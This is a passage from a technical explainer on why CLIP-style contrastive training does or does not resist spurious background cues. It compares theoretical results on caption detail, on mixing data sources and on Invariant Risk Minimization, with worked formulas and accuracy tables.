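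The caption contains the same two numbers as the picture, in a different form. Each encoder just multiplies its input by a matrix. The contrastive loss is a simplified version of CLIP's, with an extra term that keeps the weights small.

After training, the similarity between an image and a text is approximately a weighted sum of products of an image feature and a text feature. Each weight is proportional to the average product of the two features in the training data. This average is $1+\sigma^2$ for the object in the image and the object in the caption. It is $\mu(2p-1)$ for the background in the image and the object in the caption, which is large if that background and object usually occur together.

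A class prompt names the object and leaves out the background, so the model chooses $y=+1$ when

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{obj}}+\mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{bg}}>0$$

For an object of class $+1$ on the wrong background, $z_{\text{obj}}$ averages 1 and $z_{\text{bg}}$ averages $-\mu$. The left side then averages

$$1+\sigma^2-\mu^2(2p-1)$$

If this is negative, the model gets most of these pictures wrong. Wang and colleagues assume that $\mu$ is at least $1+\sigma^2/2$, which makes it negative when $p$ is close enough to 1. They conclude that the model has a large error on mismatched pictures and a small one on matching pictures. (Their published proof has slightly different background terms, but the conclusion holds with the ones given here.)

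This theorem shows that contrastive training can fail, but not whether training on class labels would do even worse. Wang and colleagues rely on experiments for that comparison. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of objects against colored backgrounds. In 80% of the training pictures, the background was the usual color for that kind of object. The test pictures used background colors that had been paired with the other classes.

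| Fine-tuning | ResNet-50, usual colors | ResNet-50, changed colors | ViT-B/16, usual colors | ViT-B/16, changed colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Captions naming the object | 95.7% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Captions naming the object and color | 94.1% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Class labels | 94.4% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Captions did not consistently prevent the models from relying on color. Most of the fine-tuned models scored far below the 11% expected from guessing, so they must have been following the color. Before fine-tuning, however, the models lost less than 2 points when the colors changed. The experiment shows that contrastive training can teach CLIP a new shortcut from a small, biased dataset, but it provides little evidence about the shortcuts CLIP had already learned from the web.

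The team also trained models on colored digits, replacing the text encoder with a perfect code for the digit and the color. Contrastive and label-based training again gave similar results, and both scored about 50% in one two-digit test with reversed colors. Poor text encoding therefore cannot be the only reason captions did not help.

### When detailed captions help

Xue and colleagues give the background and the object equal strength, so $\mu=1$. The average score for a mismatched picture is then $\sigma^2+2-2p$, which is always positive, so the model is right more often than wrong. The next table applies the formula to different background strengths, with $\sigma^2=1$, $p$ close to 1 and almost no variation in the background.

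| Background strength $\mu$ | Accuracy, matching background | Accuracy, mismatched background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Xue and colleagues) | 93% | 69% |
| 1.5 (lowest value in Wang and colleagues' theorem) | 98% | 45% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 16% |

The two theorems are therefore compatible. They differ mainly in whether they assume the background is stronger than the object. When the two are equally strong, the contrastive model averages 81% on the test, close to the maximum of about 85% for any model. A classifier trained on labels gets at most 67% overall and 33% on mismatched pictures, according to an earlier theorem that Xue and colleagues build on.

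The advantage comes from telling members of the same class apart. To match a caption about a brown cow with a white face to the right photograph, a model has to represent how cows differ. Representing these differences adds $\sigma^2$ to the weight of the object. Distinguishing one cow from another doesn't help a classifier trained on labels, so it relies more on a plain green field, which varies less.

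This mechanism works only if the captions describe the object's appearance. If they name only the kinds of object and background, the $\sigma^2$ in the weight disappears, and accuracy on mismatched pictures falls to about 50%. Describing the background in more detail makes almost no difference, because it doesn't change how often the background appears with the object.

Xue and colleagues tested this with colored digits too, using 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. In each class, 99.5% of the training pictures had a background in shades of that class's usual color. The contrastive model beat the label-trained one when captions distinguished the variants within each class, and lost much of its robustness when the captions did not. Wang and colleagues' captions, for both their digits and their colored objects, named the class but described no variation within it, so their experiments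 left out the detail that Xue and colleagues' result depends on.

### What pictures of other things can teach

Captions may also help when the background is a much stronger signal than the object, if pictures of other classes break the link between the two. Xue and colleagues give the example of trees, which have green leaves in most pictures labelled "tree" but may be leafless in pictures of wolves or ski slopes. Training on the label "wolf" does not require a classifier to learn about the tree, but a caption that mentions the tree provides evidence that trees need not be green.

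In their model of this effect, the classes come in $m$ pairs. Each pair has an object feature of strength 1, whose sign distinguishes the two classes, and a misleading feature of strength $\alpha$, whose sign always agrees with it in training pictures of that pair. Both features also occur in pictures of other classes, at a fraction $\beta$ of their usual strength and with independent signs. If captions mention everything, the contrastive model makes no mistakes in the test when

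$$\beta^2m>\frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta}-1+\beta^2$$

With $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, this requires more than 1,792 pairs of classes. A classifier trained on labels would score at most 60%. If objects never appeared in pictures of other classes ($\beta=0$), the contrastive model couldn't reach perfect accuracy either.

Captions can leave out some of these extra details, but with the same strengths and 10,000 pairs, they must mention each one at least 18% of the time. The model's accuracy is perfect above that threshold and at most 50% below it. Real models are unlikely to change so abruptly, but the result suggests that a caption's passing mention of a bare tree can matter as much as the name of the main object.

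The evidence from real captions is weaker. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, using two collections of captioned images. The contrastive loss gave higher effective robustness than training on labels, and replacing the captions with labels reduced that robustness. But the contrastive models were less accurate on ordinary pictures, so their accuracy on the shifted tests was about the same as that of the models trained on labels. The frozen encoders had also learned their features from other data.

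Fang and colleagues found that captions add little robustness when the images stay the same, and these results do not overturn that finding. Under the theory, one possible reason is that Flickr titles and tags may describe too little of what the pictures show.

### Why mixing sources dilutes robustness

Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler model to explain why training on Flickr and LAION together gave intermediate robustness. In their model, each collection has two classes that differ along one direction in feature space, with random noise added. A linear classifier trained on a collection learns roughly this direction. Its accuracy on a test set depends on how closely the learned direction aligns with the one that separates the test set's classes.

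More data or a better training algorithm makes the learned direction less noisy and raises accuracy on all tests together. The theory therefore reproduces the straight-line relation behind effective robustness, with a separate line for each source, on the probit scale (which is similar to the logit scale). A steeper line means greater robustness.

Let $a_i$ be the overlap between source $i$ and the reference test, and $b_i$ its overlap with the shifted test. Apart from a constant that depends only on the tests, the slope for one source is $b_i/a_i$. Training on $n_1$ examples from one source and $n_2$ from another averages their directions, so the slope becomes

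$$\frac{n_1b_1+n_2b_2}{n_1a_1+n_2a_2}$$

When the overlaps with the reference test are positive, this fraction lies between $b_1/a_1$ and $b_2/a_2$. For example, suppose both sources have an overlap of 4 with the reference test, but their overlaps with the shifted test are 1 and 3. Their slopes are 0.25 and 0.75, and an equal mixture has a slope of 0.5. Models with 84% accuracy on the reference test would then have shifted-test accuracy of about 60% if trained on the first source, 77% if trained on the second, and 69% if trained on the mixture.

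Nguyen and colleagues use the same theoretical model to prove that filtering data can improve robustness. If an existing model is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data, keeping only the examples that agree best with it improves robustness, though not beyond the existing model's level. LAION's creators did something similar when they used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly. But Nguyen and colleagues note that no one had yet shown that CLIP was more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

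The model explains dilution without invariant features, but it also leaves no room for them to develop. A linear classifier can only average the directions it learns, so it cannot identify the outlines that drawings and photographs share and then use them in a new style. The theorem is therefore compatible with the partial transfer between styles that Kempf and colleagues measured.

### Invariance across environments

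Causal theories of generalization require more than good average accuracy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) seeks a predictor whose relation to the label holds in every environment, where an environment is a set of data collected under the same conditions. The goal is low error even in the worst environment, including environments no one has sampled.

The polar bear example shows how comparing several environments can reveal that a cue is spurious. Suppose that in a second collection, snow appears behind 80% of the polar bears and 20% of the other animals. Snow then multiplies the odds of a bear by 4, instead of 19. A classifier that uses snow has to give it a different weight in each collection to be optimal in both. The animal's own features still favor a bear by 9 to 1, so a classifier that uses only those features can stay the same in both collections.

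Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this idea into a training objective. A function $\Phi$ converts the image into features, a classifier $w$ converts the features into a prediction, and $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictions. The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible classifier for these features in each environment separately. This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that grows when a small change to the classifier would reduce the error in some environment.

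An invariant predictor can be less accurate on familiar data. In the first collection, the classifier that ignores snow assigns the bear a probability of 90% on any background, while the best classifier assigns it 99.4% on snow. An invariant predictor's features also need not have the same distribution in every environment. If polar bears are common in one collection and rare in another, forcing the distributions to match could remove information about the bear.

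With a single training environment, the constraint excludes nothing, because the best classifier for that environment is automatically the best for every environment in the training data. Two environments don't help if snow appears with 95% of the bears and 5% of the other animals in both, because a classifier that relies on snow also satisfies the constraint. *Invariant Risk Minimization* also points out that pooling and shuffling data from different sources destroys the information about which correlations vary. CLIP's ordinary training pools its data, and its loss contains no invariance constraint.

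Even with labelled environments, IRM needs further assumptions. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) notes that it assumes suitable features and a shared classifier exist. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) adds that nobody can verify invariance in all environments from a limited sample of them. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the original guarantee covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

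Rosenfeld and colleagues work out how many environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs in a linear setting. If the misleading features have $d$ dimensions, IRM finds the invariant predictor when it has more than $d$ environments and otherwise relies on misleading features. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only misleading features can have a lower training error than the invariant one. For pictures, $d$ could be very large, since backgrounds, lighting and nearby objects can all vary separately.

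"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that some nonlinear predictors almost satisfy the IRM objective and behave almost perfectly in training, yet fail when test environments differ enough from the training ones. If the misleading correlations are reversed, accuracy can be close to zero. This supports the coverage account's emphasis on familiar conditions. However, the theorem proves only that such predictors exist, and a real network may learn a better one.

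Captions might make up for some of the missing environment labels, because people use the same words for photographs and drawings of an object. Lyou and colleagues argue that a model has limited capacity, so encoding style leaves less room for information about the object. They recommend training image encoders to match fixed text vectors for the class names, which carry almost no style information. But they acknowledge that a large model can learn a separate mapping from each style to the same text vector. The outputs would then match across styles without shared features, much as Kempf and colleagues saw with doodles.

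### How well web captions fit the assumptions

Web data fit some of these assumptions well. They contain thousands of kinds of objects, which vary in appearance and often appear in pictures of something else. They also include many styles, although CLIP gets no label for an image's source or style unless the caption names it.

Other assumptions hold only in part. Web captions often leave out background objects whose mention could help a model avoid learning a misleading correlation. In Wang and colleagues' small count, animal and background were almost perfectly correlated for polar bears but not for arctic foxes.

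These theoretical models assume linear encoders, but CLIP's encoders are deep nonlinear networks. Such networks can combine features in ways the linear models exclude, which could make CLIP either more robust or better at exploiting shortcuts. Xue and colleagues' experiments suggest that the mechanisms they identified also operate in nonlinear networks, but they tested this only on a small scale.

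Which theorem applies in practice depends on quantities that are largely unmeasured. In the two-class model, captions protect against a background as strong as the object but not against a much stronger one, and there is no agreed way to measure either strength in a real photograph. Xue and colleagues compared full captions with bare labels, but did not estimate how often web captions describe the details their theory requires. None of these teams measured how much the link between an object and its background varies across websites, countries or styles. If polar bears stand on snow in photographs, cartoons and paintings alike, training a model on more styles will not teach it that snow is a misleading cue.
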